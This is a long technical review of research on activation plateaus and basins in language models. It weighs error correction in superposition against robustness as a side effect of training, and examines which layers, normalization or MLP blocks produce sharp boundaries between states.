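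After only one layer, an activation probably still reflects mostly the token at its own position. The formula for d(α) adds to this effect because every run uses the first prompt's earlier tokens. If two unrelated passages both end in "the", the interpolation changes only what the first layer has added to that word, so the two activations may already be close together. If the last words differ, the path ends with the second passage's last activation in the first passage's context, a combination that no text has produced. The hand-picked pairs avoid this problem because their beginnings are identical. They also show that different last words do not always cause a jump, since "mist" and "dust" gave a nearly straight line. But there are only three such pairs, so the evidence that regions correspond to meaning rather than word identity is weak.

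The straight lines are also hard to interpret. Janiak and colleagues take a straight line as a sign that both prompts lie in the same region, but untrained models, which have no visible regions, give nearly straight lines too. A straight line also means that the output keeps changing as the activation moves through the supposed region, and dividing by d(1) hides how large this change is. If "mist" and "dust" lead to almost the same output, the change is tiny, and the region could still count as one state. If d(1) is large, the model responds gradually to the difference between the prompts, and position within the region matters. Absolute distances would help distinguish these cases.

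The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs is smaller in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. A commenter on their online post distinguished between existing regions becoming more stable during training, perhaps through error correction, and regions splitting as the model learns subtler differences. Splitting would explain the Qwen2 result, but it makes the discretization reading harder to test. If regions keep splitting until "mist" and "dust" have one each, there may be nearly as many regions as distinguishable inputs, and describing an activation by its region would simplify very little.

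Some model families may also lack such boundaries. Gemma was the exception in the interpolation experiments, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using rotations. Their result shows that the model is robust to small changes, but not that it has a sharp boundary between one real activation and another.

The slices cannot show how many regions there are. A plane through three activations is a very small sample of a 4,096-dimensional space, and the colours measure similarity to only three outputs. Regions whose outputs resemble none of the three all look dark, so the pictures cannot distinguish them. Each colour also comes from a run on a different prompt, so a picture can overlay three functions instead of mapping one. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on size is indirect and that a direct estimate of the size or number of regions would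 strengthen it.

### What would show that states are discrete

Stronger evidence would show that the layers pull intermediate activations to a few fixed outcomes. If a researcher starts with many points between two real activations, most should end up in tight clusters after enough layers, with few in between. Replacing an activation with any other from the same cluster should leave later computation unchanged. The number of clusters should also level off as the researcher adds more prompts.

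This standard is hard for a transformer to meet, because each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a difference between two activations persists unless a later block cancels it. The activations would also have to merge well before the last layer. A commenter on Janiak and colleagues' post gave the example of two prompts that lead to "Albert Einstein", one describing a German physicist by his hair and the other asking who came up with general relativity. Their final activations have to be similar in some respects because they produce the same prediction, so convergence in the middle layers would be more informative.

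A pull on perturbed activations does not by itself show that a model's internal states are discrete, because the model could be correcting activations toward a continuous set of valid states. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise the possibility that real activations lie on a manifold, a smooth surface of much lower dimension than the whole activation space, and that later layers push small deviations back onto it. Random perturbations would then have little effect, although activations could still vary smoothly from one valid state to another.

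Interpolation does not always distinguish discrete states from a continuous set of valid states. Suppose all points on a circle are valid states, and later layers push any other point straight outward or inward onto the circle. If a researcher moves at constant speed along the straight line between two valid states 90° apart, the corrected state moves twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends. If the states are 170° apart, it moves about 130 times as fast, which looks like a jump between two discrete states. A better test would go around the circle, using real texts that change in small steps.

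### Basins in trained models

Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the layers of GPT-2 Large pull interpolated points toward the two original prompts. The boundary sharpens layer by layer, as it would have to if the points were merging into two outcomes. However, they concentrated on a pair of prompts with a clear jump, and they also show a pair with fairly straight curves.

Finlayson and colleagues offer the most extensive evidence for basins, including the barriers between pairs of real activations. They also measured how an activation's length changes as it passes through a layer. Real activations usually grow moderately. Random activations with the same mean and covariance often shrink, which means the layer's update points against the activation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this is unlikely by chance. As the random activations pass through more layers, they grow more like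 real ones. The layers seem to move them toward the region that real activations occupy, but this would also happen if that region were a continuous manifold.

Their experiments on refusal come closer to showing separate states. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they mapped how strongly the layers stretch the space around the activations of a response, along a direction associated with refusing requests. Many of the maps had two basins, one containing activations from a refusal to explain how to poison someone and the other containing activations from an answer about why the sky is blue. When they moved just the first activation of the answer about the sky into the refusal basin, the model refused the question, and most of the later activations also fell on the refusal side.

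The researchers found similar basins for English, Chinese and Greek in Llama 3.1 8B. Along the direction from English to Chinese, activations in one basin led to English tokens and those in the other led to Chinese tokens. The researchers then pushed each English activation along this direction, aiming for the point in the neighbouring basin where the output changes most slowly. On web text, this produced 77.9% Chinese tokens, compared with 74.8% when every activation was pushed by the same distance, tuned in advance. The improvement suggests that the basins matter to the output, although some of it may come from adjusting the distance for each activation, regardless of how that distance is chosen.

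The number of basins that appear depends on which directions the map covers, so the basins do not give a single list of states. On the language maps, all the English activations share one basin, yet Finlayson and colleagues also find barriers between random pairs of activations from mostly English text. They suggest that the space has a hierarchical structure, but describe their work as largely exploratory. They expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a manifold.

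*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) also reports clusters within clusters. Prompts about the same fictional world, such as Harry Potter or Star Wars, have similar activations at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, even if they share almost no keywords. Programming languages form clusters at layer 19. Arithmetic prompts cluster first by number of digits, then by operation, and then by the number added or subtracted. Chytas and Singh explain the clustering by a map that repeatedly draws points together, but they require the map to be contracting when they fit it to the data, so the fit cannot show that the model's own layers contract. The clusters alone also do not show what would happen to an activation placed between them.

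In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the path of one prompt's activations through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and projected it onto the two directions in which activations vary most. They then replaced activations with points from a grid on this plane. After a replacement at layer 7, 15 or 23, the activation tended to return toward its normal path. After a replacement at layer 0 or 31, it often ended up far from it. This is evidence of correction toward a single path, but a test of discrete states would need several possible destinations and a sharp boundary between the starting points that lead to each.

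*Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why such clusters might form. In its idealised network of attention layers, token vectors gather into clusters if attention is focused sharply enough on a few tokens, and later layers damp small deviations within each cluster. The clusters as a whole can still rotate freely, so even this model has a continuous range of stable states. The model also concerns tokens within one text, and its clusters come from attention, whereas the plateaus in GPT-2 Large depend mainly on the MLP blocks.

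### Evidence for graded states

Numbers are a natural set of inputs that change in small steps. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the activations of six models for different numerals. The distance between two activations grew smoothly with the difference between the logarithms of the numbers, with an extra gap where the number of digits changes, as between 99 and 100. A formula that included both the smooth growth and the extra gap fitted better than a purely continuous one at every primary layer tested. The models therefore represent a category boundary while still distinguishing numbers within each category.

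Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, argue against discreteness more directly. They modified attention so that each token can have a duration, which determines its weight, and then asked Llama 3 8B how many fruits appear in "apple apple apple apple". As they shortened the four tokens, the answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Across 200 such counting tasks, they found 190% more distinct answers than if the model had simply counted tokens. They call this incompatible with a discrete interpretation of the model's behaviour.

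Marro and colleagues' result rules out a model that responds only to whole tokens, but discrete internal states could also produce it. Each of the four answers dominates over some range of durations, much as it would if the activation crossed three boundaries in turn. The result is, however, evidence against any account that allows only two outcomes per path. They also report that vectors halfway between two token embeddings can have a meaning distinct from that of either token.

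Tasks with discrete rules do not guarantee discrete activations. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) cites work by Torre and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, using the same weights at each step. These networks learned to imitate a system that switches between a few hidden states, but their internal dynamics were continuous. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes recurrent networks whose internal states do merge during training until they form a finite set. The paper also reports on a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction. States split and then merged in its attention matrix, but the hidden layer showed no clear pattern of merging. The paper attributes the difference partly to architecture, since a recurrent network can return to an earlier state and apply the same step again, while a transformer's layers run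 only once for each token.

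## The case that plateaus are a side effect of training

In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's first results from GPT-2, Lawrence Chan argued that good performance alone would be enough to produce plateaus.

### Chan's argument

Chan started from two assumptions. The first is that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text, where the right behaviour does not depend on most small variations in the input. The second is that the model encodes information along particular directions and reads it from those directions to compute its output. Both assumptions can hold in a model that has fewer features than dimensions.

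Plateaus follow from correct behaviour. Chan's example was a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, preceded by five solved examples. Swapping those examples for others shifts the activation a little but leaves the task and the question the same. If the model uses the examples to answer correctly both times, its logits cannot change much. Real texts have many near neighbours like this, so Chan expected flat areas around real activations. Training does not particularly push a model to respond consistently far from the training data, so random activations need not have plateaus.

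A random perturbation barely changes the reading along any one read-off direction, while an equally long perturbation along that direction changes it by the perturbation's full length. Chan used this to explain why perturbations toward other real activations had more effect than random ones, and why they had less effect when mixed with a random direction. He regarded the results mainly as a check that the measuring techniques worked.

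The read-off argument cannot explain the plateau. If the model reads an activation x along a fixed direction r, a push δ changes the reading r·x by r·δ, whatever x is. In the plateau experiment, the same kind of random push had less effect on real activations than on random ones. Something nonlinear must cause that difference, and of Chan's two assumptions, only correct behaviour gives a reason to expect it.

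However, the need to behave correctly constrains only how the model handles differences that real texts produce. Training prepares the model for the change in activation caused by swapping the solved examples in a prompt, but rotating the activation 40° toward a random direction probably produces one that no text would. The argument therefore also assumes that robustness to natural variation carries over to random variation.

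Research on classifiers shows that a network can perform well without being flat in every direction around its inputs. A network can classify an input correctly but misclassify an adversarial example, which is the same input with a small, carefully chosen change. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that the boundaries between classes lie close to natural inputs within large subspaces, across several architectures and datasets. Good performance makes some flatness likely, but does not determine how far it extends or in which directions.

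### Heimersheim's reply

Heimersheim found the point about correct behaviour reasonable but did not think it was an explanation, because it gives a reason for a model to be insensitive to small changes but no mechanism. He listed three possible mechanisms.

The explanation he thought least likely was that perturbations do change the model's scores, but the top token leads by so much that the answer stays the same. He did not expect this to produce plateaus in KL divergence, which takes all the probabilities into account. But KL divergence can still be very small when the model is nearly certain. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and a perturbation narrows the gap between their logits by 2. If the gap falls from 10 to 8, the KL divergence is about 0.0002, but if it falls from 2 to 0, the divergence is 0.33. However, models are seldom that certain of the next token in short fragments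 of web text, and the L2 distance between late activations does not depend on the model's confidence.

He thought it somewhat more likely that layer normalization, the conversion into logits or the softmax shrinks the difference at the end. But the difference between random directions and directions toward other real activations disappeared when he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, which he took as evidence against this explanation.

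This test is weaker evidence about plateaus than it looks. It compared two kinds of direction from a real activation rather than comparing real and random starting points, and the baseline problem that Lee and Heimersheim identified may account for much of the original difference between directions. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the final conversion into probabilities also affects the shape of KL curves. The better evidence against this explanation is that plateaus also appear in L2 distance at a late layer, before that conversion.

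Heimersheim's favored explanation was that the layers in between damp a perturbation when the model is processing something like its usual input. He took this to be Chan's view as well, but it didn't explain how the layers do this. The simplest mechanism he could think of was a threshold. A ReLU unit whose input is −2 still outputs zero if a perturbation raises that input by less than 2, while a unit at −0.5 becomes active if its input rises by 1. For this to explain the plateau, more units would have to be away from their thresholds with real activations than with random ones.

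He concluded that the results still required some kind of error correction, but conceded that it need not be the kind that superposition theory describes. He also wondered whether any other theory was compatible with superposition.

GPT-2 may behave oddly on activations unlike those it normally produces, as he acknowledged in his report. If so, the contrast between real and random starting points might arise because the random ones are unusually fragile, not because the model protects the real ones. This explanation has less support in newer models. Finlayson and colleagues found low sensitivity around random activations too, provided these had realistic covariance. Their result is also hard to reconcile with Chan's view that there is no reason for consistency far from real data, although it covers only a few layers at a time.

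### Sensitivity near training data

The idea that networks are flattest around their data is older than the work on language models. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, studied thousands of fully connected networks that classify images. They measured how strongly the class probabilities respond to each pixel with the size of the Jacobian,

‖J‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ (∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ)²)

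where pᵢ is the probability of class i and xⱼ is the value of pixel j. If small random noise with variance ε is added to every pixel, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about ε‖J‖². They also counted how many units switch on or off along a path through the space of images.

One comparison used a network that classified all its training images of handwritten digits correctly. It measured sensitivity along three ellipses: one through three images of different digits, one through three images of the same digit, and one through random parts of the space. By both measures, the network was much more stable near the training images than away from them.

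The Jacobian result could partly reflect confidence, because probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely respond to changes in the logits. The switching count does not have this problem, and it also supports Heimersheim's suggestion about thresholds, since fewer units switch near the training data.

The researchers then compared networks that had all reached 100% accuracy on their training images to see what affects sensitivity. Networks trained on random labels were more sensitive than those trained on true labels, so fitting the data does not by itself make a network flat. The answers a network is trained to give also have to vary slowly across similar inputs, as Chan assumed. Networks trained on the full dataset at every step were also more sensitive than those trained on small random batches, so flatness depends partly on the training method, not just on the task.

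Novak and colleagues argue that robustness is linked to good performance on new images because small changes to a natural image usually don't change its correct label. They warn against assuming the same for other tasks, such as weather forecasting. In text, replacing "big" with "large" usually makes little difference to what follows, but adding "not" can reverse it. Language models should therefore learn to ignore some small changes and respond strongly to others.

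If a network is flat around its data and still gives different answers to different inputs, it must change more quickly somewhere in between. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, studied where this happens. They calculated how much a network enlarges or shrinks a small patch of input space when it maps the patch to a hidden layer:

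magnification = √det(JᵀJ)

Here J is the Jacobian of the hidden layer's values, not of the class probabilities. In very wide networks with random weights, magnification depends only on the length of the input vector. After the researchers trained small networks to separate points on either side of a wavy line, magnification was highest near the line.

Larger image classifiers behaved similarly. On a path between an image of a horse and one of a frog, magnification was highest where the classification changed and low near the two images. This contrast increased from the first to the last of the network's four blocks. Magnification did not rise between three correctly classified images of the same class, but it rose near misplaced class boundaries. This concentration of magnification at boundaries resembles the sharpening that Janiak and colleagues saw in OLMo during training.

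Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that magnification near a boundary is "in some sense necessarily true" when researchers measure it at a classifier's output, because the outputs on the two sides must differ for the network to classify the points correctly. Chan makes a similar argument. The finding by Zavatone-Veth and colleagues is less trivial because it concerns hidden layers, where correct classification does not obviously require magnification near the boundary.

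The wavy-line task is a useful test of the side-effect reading because it has only two input dimensions, while the widest network had 250 hidden units. That network had plenty of room for everything it needed to represent, yet training still produced regions of low and high sensitivity, so superposition is not necessary for this pattern. But the task has two separate categories, so we can't tell from it whether similar regions would form in a network whose outputs should vary smoothly.

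Training without labels comes closer to that case, but the results are mixed. A network trained with Barlow Twins, a method that learns from unlabelled images, still had high magnification near the boundaries of a simple classifier later trained on its features. A network trained with SimCLR, another such method, showed no clear pattern, possibly because SimCLR normalizes the representation. Even unlabelled images contain distinct kinds of object, though. All these experiments also used either toy problems or thin slices of a much larger space.

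### Returning to the surface of real activations

A model could also learn robustness by returning perturbed activations to a manifold, the smooth, lower-dimensional surface on which real activations may lie. Suppose the surface has 40 dimensions and the activation space has 4,096. A random push typically has √(40/4096), or about 10%, of its length along the surface. If the layers remove the rest, a push of length 10 shrinks to about 1. The output then barely changes, even if the model responds to every small movement along the surface.

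Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider this mechanism broadly consistent with their results. Unlike feature-specific error correction, it does not need features to have fixed directions throughout the space. The surface can curve, so a direction that runs along it at one activation may point away from it at another.

The two kinds of correction would treat some perturbations differently:

| Perturbation | Rounding each feature | Return to a smooth surface |
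|---|---|---|
| Small push in a random direction | Removed | Mostly removed |
| Small change toward a similar valid activation | Removed if no feature crosses its threshold | Kept |
| Small push along one inactive feature | Removed | Kept if the surface extends that way |

If the only valid activations are sums of a few features that are either on or off, returning an activation to the nearest valid one is the same as correcting its features. The manifold reading differs from error correction only if activations can also vary smoothly from one valid state to another.

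Finlayson and colleagues found that random activations come to grow in length like real ones over successive layers. A return toward real activations would explain this. They also tested synthetic activations that preserved less of the statistics of real ones. Some had random directions but realistic lengths. For others, they shuffled each coordinate among real activations, which kept its mean and variance but destroyed its correlations with other coordinates. In an example from Llama, the activation with a random direction moved almost immediately into the broad region where lengths grow slowly. The shuffled activation eventually reached a small peak in growth within that region, where real activations typically lie.

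However, a synthetic activation could match real ones in how its length grows and still be far from any activation that a text would produce.

The perturbations by Fernando and Guitchounts are harder to interpret. They rebuilt each perturbed activation from only its position on a two-dimensional grid and the average activation, which discarded nearly all the information about the prompt. If the activation then returned to the prompt's usual path, either that path was similar for most prompts or the model recovered information from elsewhere, perhaps from earlier tokens through attention. Neither would show that layers send small deviations back to a nearby point on a surface.

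Correction also seems to be incomplete. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), models received two copies of the same sentence, with noise added to the activations of one, and could identify the noisy copy. The paper speculates that models track how far a sentence is from the expected manifold. If the layers had removed all the noise before anything else could respond to it, the models could not have detected it. The noise may have been too large to correct, or later tokens may have read the activations before correction was finished.

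### Why models are robust, and how

Training rewards a model only for its predictions on text, so robustness to a researcher's random perturbations is a side effect under every explanation of plateaus. Even in superposition theory, error-correcting layers remove random perturbations only because they resemble interference. The disagreement is about what training does encourage, which could be removing interference, making consistent predictions across similar texts, or both.

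"Side effect of training" and "error correction" are compatible as general descriptions, because one explains why a model becomes robust while the other describes what its layers do to a perturbation. Training could favour consistent predictions, which the model could achieve with thresholds that also suppress interference.

The two explanations compete when researchers use plateaus as evidence for computation in superposition. Suppose someone expects plateaus with 95% probability in a model that computes in superposition and with 90% probability in one that performs equally well but does not. If they start with 50% confidence in superposition, finding a plateau should raise it only to about 51%. Chan's argument matters mainly because it makes the second probability high. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also accept that plateaus may reflect learned robustness, and that a model might correct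 errors even if plateaus are the wrong sign to look for.

Small networks with known features could help separate the explanations. A researcher could keep the task the same and widen the network until every feature has its own dimension. If plateaus exist mainly to suppress interference, they should fade as the interference disappears. If they form because similar inputs have similar correct answers, they should remain. The researcher could also keep the width and number of features fixed but make the correct answers change more abruptly between similar inputs. Plateaus that come from the task should then shrink, while those that suppress interference should remain as long as features still interfere.

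## Which parts of the network produce plateaus

A perturbation passes through every later layer before it reaches the output, so something in those layers must flatten the response. The candidates are the normalization before each block, the attention blocks and the MLP blocks. Shinkle and Heimersheim removed or froze each of them in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large and found that plateaus depend mainly on the MLP blocks and grow flatter with every layer the perturbation crosses.

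### Normalization

Rescaling activations to a standard length makes a straight path turn unevenly. Suppose two activations A and B have the same length r and an angle θ between them. The straight path between them cuts through the inside of the sphere on which both lie, so the vector is shortest halfway. A step of a given size turns a short vector more than a long one. At a fraction t of the way, the direction turns at the rate

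r² sin θ / ‖A + t(B − A)‖²

At the midpoint, this is larger than at either end by a factor of

2 / (1 + cos θ)

The factor is 2 for orthogonal vectors and about 1.4 for a pair with a cosine of 0.42 (65° apart). Typical pairs in GPT-2 small have a cosine of 0.6 to 0.75, based on the lengths and distances researchers measured there, so their factor is only about 1.15 to 1.25.

Janiak and colleagues used straight paths, which tend to pass well inside the sphere because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal, and the midpoint between two orthogonal vectors on the sphere is 29% shorter than the vectors themselves. They had expected the high dimensionality to keep most paths close to the sphere. Their main result still holds. If the output simply followed the direction of the rescaled activation, the steepest slope for an orthogonal pair would be about 1.3 on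 their scale, and their sharpest pairs exceeded 10. Their untrained OLMo models also gave nearly straight lines, despite having the same normalization as the trained ones.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the activation at constant length, which removes the effect at the first step because equal steps turn the activation by equal angles. Shinkle and Heimersheim also rotated the direction evenly from one activation to the other, but they let the length change evenly between the two original lengths. Neither method controls the length at later layers, after the blocks have added their outputs.

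A more direct test is to remove layer normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) did this for GPT-2 models up to the largest, GPT-2 XL, by replacing layer normalization with a linear operation and training the models further to restore most of the lost performance. Shinkle and Heimersheim used the GPT-2 Large version. Its curves were almost the same as the ordinary model's, but the plateaus were slightly less sharp, perhaps because the extra training was too short to restore them fully.

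A model can therefore have plateaus without normalization, but normalization may still contribute in models that have it. The variant started from weights learned with normalization, and its MLP blocks may have taken over some of normalization's role, so a model trained without normalization from the start would give a cleaner test. In the ordinary model, the residual stream becomes shorter around the plateau boundary, and normalization magnifies differences between short vectors. This shortening could help cause the boundary, or it could be a consequence, because a late activation near the boundary is probably a mixture of the activations for the two prompts, and a mixture of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their average length.

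### Changes of length and changes of direction

Normalization makes a model robust to changes in an activation's length, because the next block's output stays the same and only its size relative to the residual stream changes.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared such changes of length with random rotations in Pythia-410M, matched so that both moved the activation by the same distance δ. Activations at the layers they used have lengths of about 15 to 25, and a rotation with a δ of 5 turns a vector of length 20 by about 14°. The table shows how much each change raised the model's prediction loss above its original value of 4.107.

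| δ | Increase from changing length | Increase from rotating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |

The loss from changing an activation's length stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply, much like a plateau curve, while the loss from rotating it climbs from the start. A straight-line perturbation that mostly changes length could therefore produce an apparent plateau that is only an effect of normalization. This effect does not explain plateaus in rotation experiments.

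The steady climb for rotations is consistent with the plateaus found elsewhere, because Vardhan and Teja changed the activations of all tokens at eight successive layers, whereas plateau experiments usually change one token at one layer. Their claim that a rotation with a δ of 5 grows 24.8-fold by the last layer is also harder to interpret, because they measure the growth from a point before seven of the eight changes. After the eighth change, the displacement still grew from 35.9 to 123.8. But 35.9 is more than the typical length of an activation, so this growth is little evidence about small perturbations.

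They also tried to trace the damage by restoring parts of the original computation. Restoring the attention outputs undid 28.4% of the damage from rotations and 15.2% of the damage from changes of length. Restoring the normalized inputs undid 13.7% of the rotation damage and 29.9% of the length damage. About 70% of each kind of damage remained unexplained, and they did not try restoring the MLP outputs.

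Rotations do not always do more damage than changes of length. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, small changes of length did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization causes this reversal, but RMSNorm removes an activation's length just as ordinary layer normalization does, so the type of normalization does not explain it by itself. The result also depends on the task. When Pythia-410M had to choose between a correct and an incorrect verb form, changes of length with a δ of 5 lowered its accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, and rotations lowered it by 1.6.

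### Freezing the attention and MLP blocks

Attention blocks and MLP blocks could both, in principle, produce a plateau. Attention converts scores into weights using softmax, which flattens at both ends. Suppose part of an attention block divides its weight between two tokens, and the difference between their scores rises evenly from −5 to 5. The weight on one token then rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, and nearly half of that rise happens in the middle fifth of the path. MLP blocks contain thousands of units that respond weakly on one side of a threshold and strongly on the other.

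Shinkle and Heimersheim tested the attention and MLP blocks separately. They interpolated between the last-token activations of prompts such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They then froze the attention blocks by replacing each one's output with its average over the path, so any change in the result had to come through the MLP blocks. The curves hardly changed. When they froze the MLP blocks in the same way, the plateaus disappeared.

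Changes in the MLP outputs are therefore necessary for these plateaus and nearly sufficient. The test provides weaker evidence about attention in general, because the interpolation changes only the last token. In GPT-2, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the earlier tokens' keys and values stay the same along the path. Attention may matter more when a perturbation affects several tokens, as it did in Pythia-410M.

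The result also does not show why the MLP blocks produce plateaus. Freezing all of them removes most of the nonlinearity that acts on the last token, and a network with little nonlinearity cannot have sharp boundaries. All three interpretations of plateaus require some nonlinear component, and the MLP blocks are the obvious place for it.

### What the MLP blocks do at a boundary

To see how the MLP blocks produce the boundary, Shinkle and Heimersheim measured each block's sensitivity (the size of its Jacobian) at every step along the path. Sensitivity was low on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary. The peaks were broad in early layers and narrower in later ones.

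The narrow peaks in later layers are partly a consequence of earlier layers. Once the first layers have moved most of the points toward one prompt or the other, a later layer receives intermediate inputs only from the few steps near the boundary. If it is more sensitive to intermediate inputs, its peak must be narrow and near the boundary. The broad peaks in the early layers are therefore more informative. The measure also includes directions in which the activation does not move, so a peak does not prove greater sensitivity along the path, which Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest measuring separately.

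They also counted how many MLP units switched on or off at each step. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, so they treated a unit as on if its output was positive. They divided each count by the distance the block's input had moved, because a larger movement at the boundary would switch more units anyway. Switching was still moderately denser at the boundary in most layers, but not for a pair of prompts without plateaus. This fits Heimersheim's earlier suggestion that units are further from their thresholds around real activations.

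However, a steady MLP output does not by itself remove a perturbation, because a difference in the residual stream persists until a block cancels it. The relative distance that Shinkle and Heimersheim plot cannot show whether that happens. Suppose a perturbed activation differs from the original by 1, and the activations for the two prompts are 20 apart, so the relative distance is 5%. It falls to 1% if later layers shrink the difference to 0.2, but also if they leave the difference at 1 and push the two prompts 100 apart. The curve looks equally flat in both cases, but the layers correct the perturbation only in the first. The second can still protect the output, because the perturbation becomes small compared with the features that later blocks use. Plotting the unscaled distance at each layer would distinguish the two cases.

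### Many mild layers make a sharp step

Shinkle and Heimersheim varied the layer where they interpolated and the layer where they recorded the result. When they interpolated early and recorded at each later layer, the plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper layer by layer. When they always recorded after the last layer, interpolating earlier gave sharper boundaries. They also moved the two layers through the network while keeping the number of layers between them fixed. The number of layers in between mattered most. Early layers sharpened the boundary somewhat more than late ones, but even late layers produced plateaus.

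Their explanation is that the sensitivities of successive layers roughly multiply. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let x be the position of an activation between those for two prompts, with 0 for one prompt and 1 for the other. Suppose every layer moves it according to the curve

s(x) = 3x² − 2x³

This is a gentle S-shaped curve. It leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged, and its slope never exceeds 1.5. An activation that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.216 after one layer, then to 0.120, 0.040 and 0.005 over the next three.

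| Layers crossed | Start at 0.30 | Start at 0.45 | Start at 0.55 | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.389 | 0.611 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.336 | 0.664 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 0.737 | 5.1 |
| 8 | below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 25.6 |

In this example, the activations that start at 0.45 and 0.55 are still close together after one layer but almost at opposite ends after eight, although no single layer makes a discrete choice. Layers in a real model can steepen the curve much less than these do. GPT-2 Large has 35 layers after the first, and they would produce a total slope of 10 if each steepened the curve by only about 7%.

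In the example, every layer is steepest at the same point, and a single number describes the activation. Real layers differ, and activations can move off the path between the two prompts. Shinkle and Heimersheim also used one model and a small number of prompt pairs.

Depth may partly explain why Janiak and colleagues found sharper boundaries in larger models. The OLMo model they tested with 1 billion parameters has 16 layers, and the one with 7 billion has 32. The Qwen2 models they tested, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, both have 28 layers, so any difference in sharpness between those two must have another cause. Depth also cannot explain why boundaries sharpen during training, since the number of layers stays the same.

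### Layers that undo each other's work

If layers removed perturbations, we might see signs of it when a model processes ordinary text. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer just added to the residual stream.

They measured the cosine between the contributions of different layers over about 100,000 tokens, where a layer's contribution is everything its attention and MLP blocks add. If layers only added new information, the cosines should be around zero or above. For neighbouring layers, the average was about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. If two contributions are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

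The cancellation between neighbouring layers is unlikely to be due to chance. When Patrawala and colleagues paired the contributions of neighbouring layers from different tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine was close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The cancellation also developed during training in OLMo 7B, where it was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%. MLP blocks account for most of the cancellation. Their outputs oppose those of the attention and MLP blocks just before them, while the attention blocks tend to reinforce one another.

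An experiment tested whether a layer responds directly to the previous one by scaling the previous layer's contribution up or down before passing it on. The next layer's opposition to this contribution grew almost in proportion to its size, but began to weaken when more than two extra copies were added. When the contribution was removed altogether, the next layer often wrote something similar in its place, especially in early layers.

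The cancellation is also selective. The researchers approximated a layer by its Jacobian and found directions in which it responds to a small push of size 1 by adding λ in the same direction. After the layer, the push has the size

1 + λ

If λ is −1, the layer erases the push. If λ is 0, the push stays as it is, and if λ is 0.5, it grows by half. For neighbouring layers that oppose each other, λ clustered around −1 and around 0.5 for the main directions of the earlier contribution. For other neighbouring layers, it clustered around 0. So an opposing layer erases some parts of the earlier contribution and strengthens others, rather than shrinking all of it evenly.

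Patrawala and colleagues propose, but did not test, the idea that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the context to keep only "million".

Such a process would correct errors in the everyday sense, but not necessarily the errors that superposition theory is about. Interference consists of many small false readings, and the rounding layers in the theory remove them because they are small. Removing "hundred" and "thousand" would instead erase two full-strength features because they do not fit the context. The nearly proportional response does not look like rounding either, because shrinking every reading along a direction by the same percentage leaves interference just as large relative to the true signal. The selective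 erasing could still help if the erased directions carry mostly interference, but nobody has identified what they contain.

Plateaus also do not depend on this kind of cancellation. Patrawala and colleagues found the cancellation in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Yet GPT-2 has clear plateaus, and Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for Phi. Gemma 2 has especially strong cancellation, but Gemma was the only family that did not show the usual sharp boundaries in the interpolation experiments.

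Normalization may also explain the cancellation. Normalizing a block's input removes information about the length of the residual stream vector, so the block may add too much and the next layer may then cancel part of it. Patrawala and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because the cancellation is selective. It also persists in Gemma 2, which normalizes both the inputs and outputs of its blocks, and in OLMo 2, which normalizes only the outputs.

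### What the mechanism says about the three readings

Plateaus already form in the intermediate layers of GPT-2 Large, so the final conversion into probabilities does not create them. Heimersheim's twelfth-layer test had suggested the same. A sudden switch in attention does not cause them either, at least for changes to the last token.

Gradual sharpening also limits which kinds of error correction could explain the plateaus. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, a single rounding layer removes any perturbation below its threshold, so further layers would have nothing left to flatten. In GPT-2 Large, further layers continue the flattening, so if the model corrects errors, each layer must remove only part of them, or different layers must correct different features.

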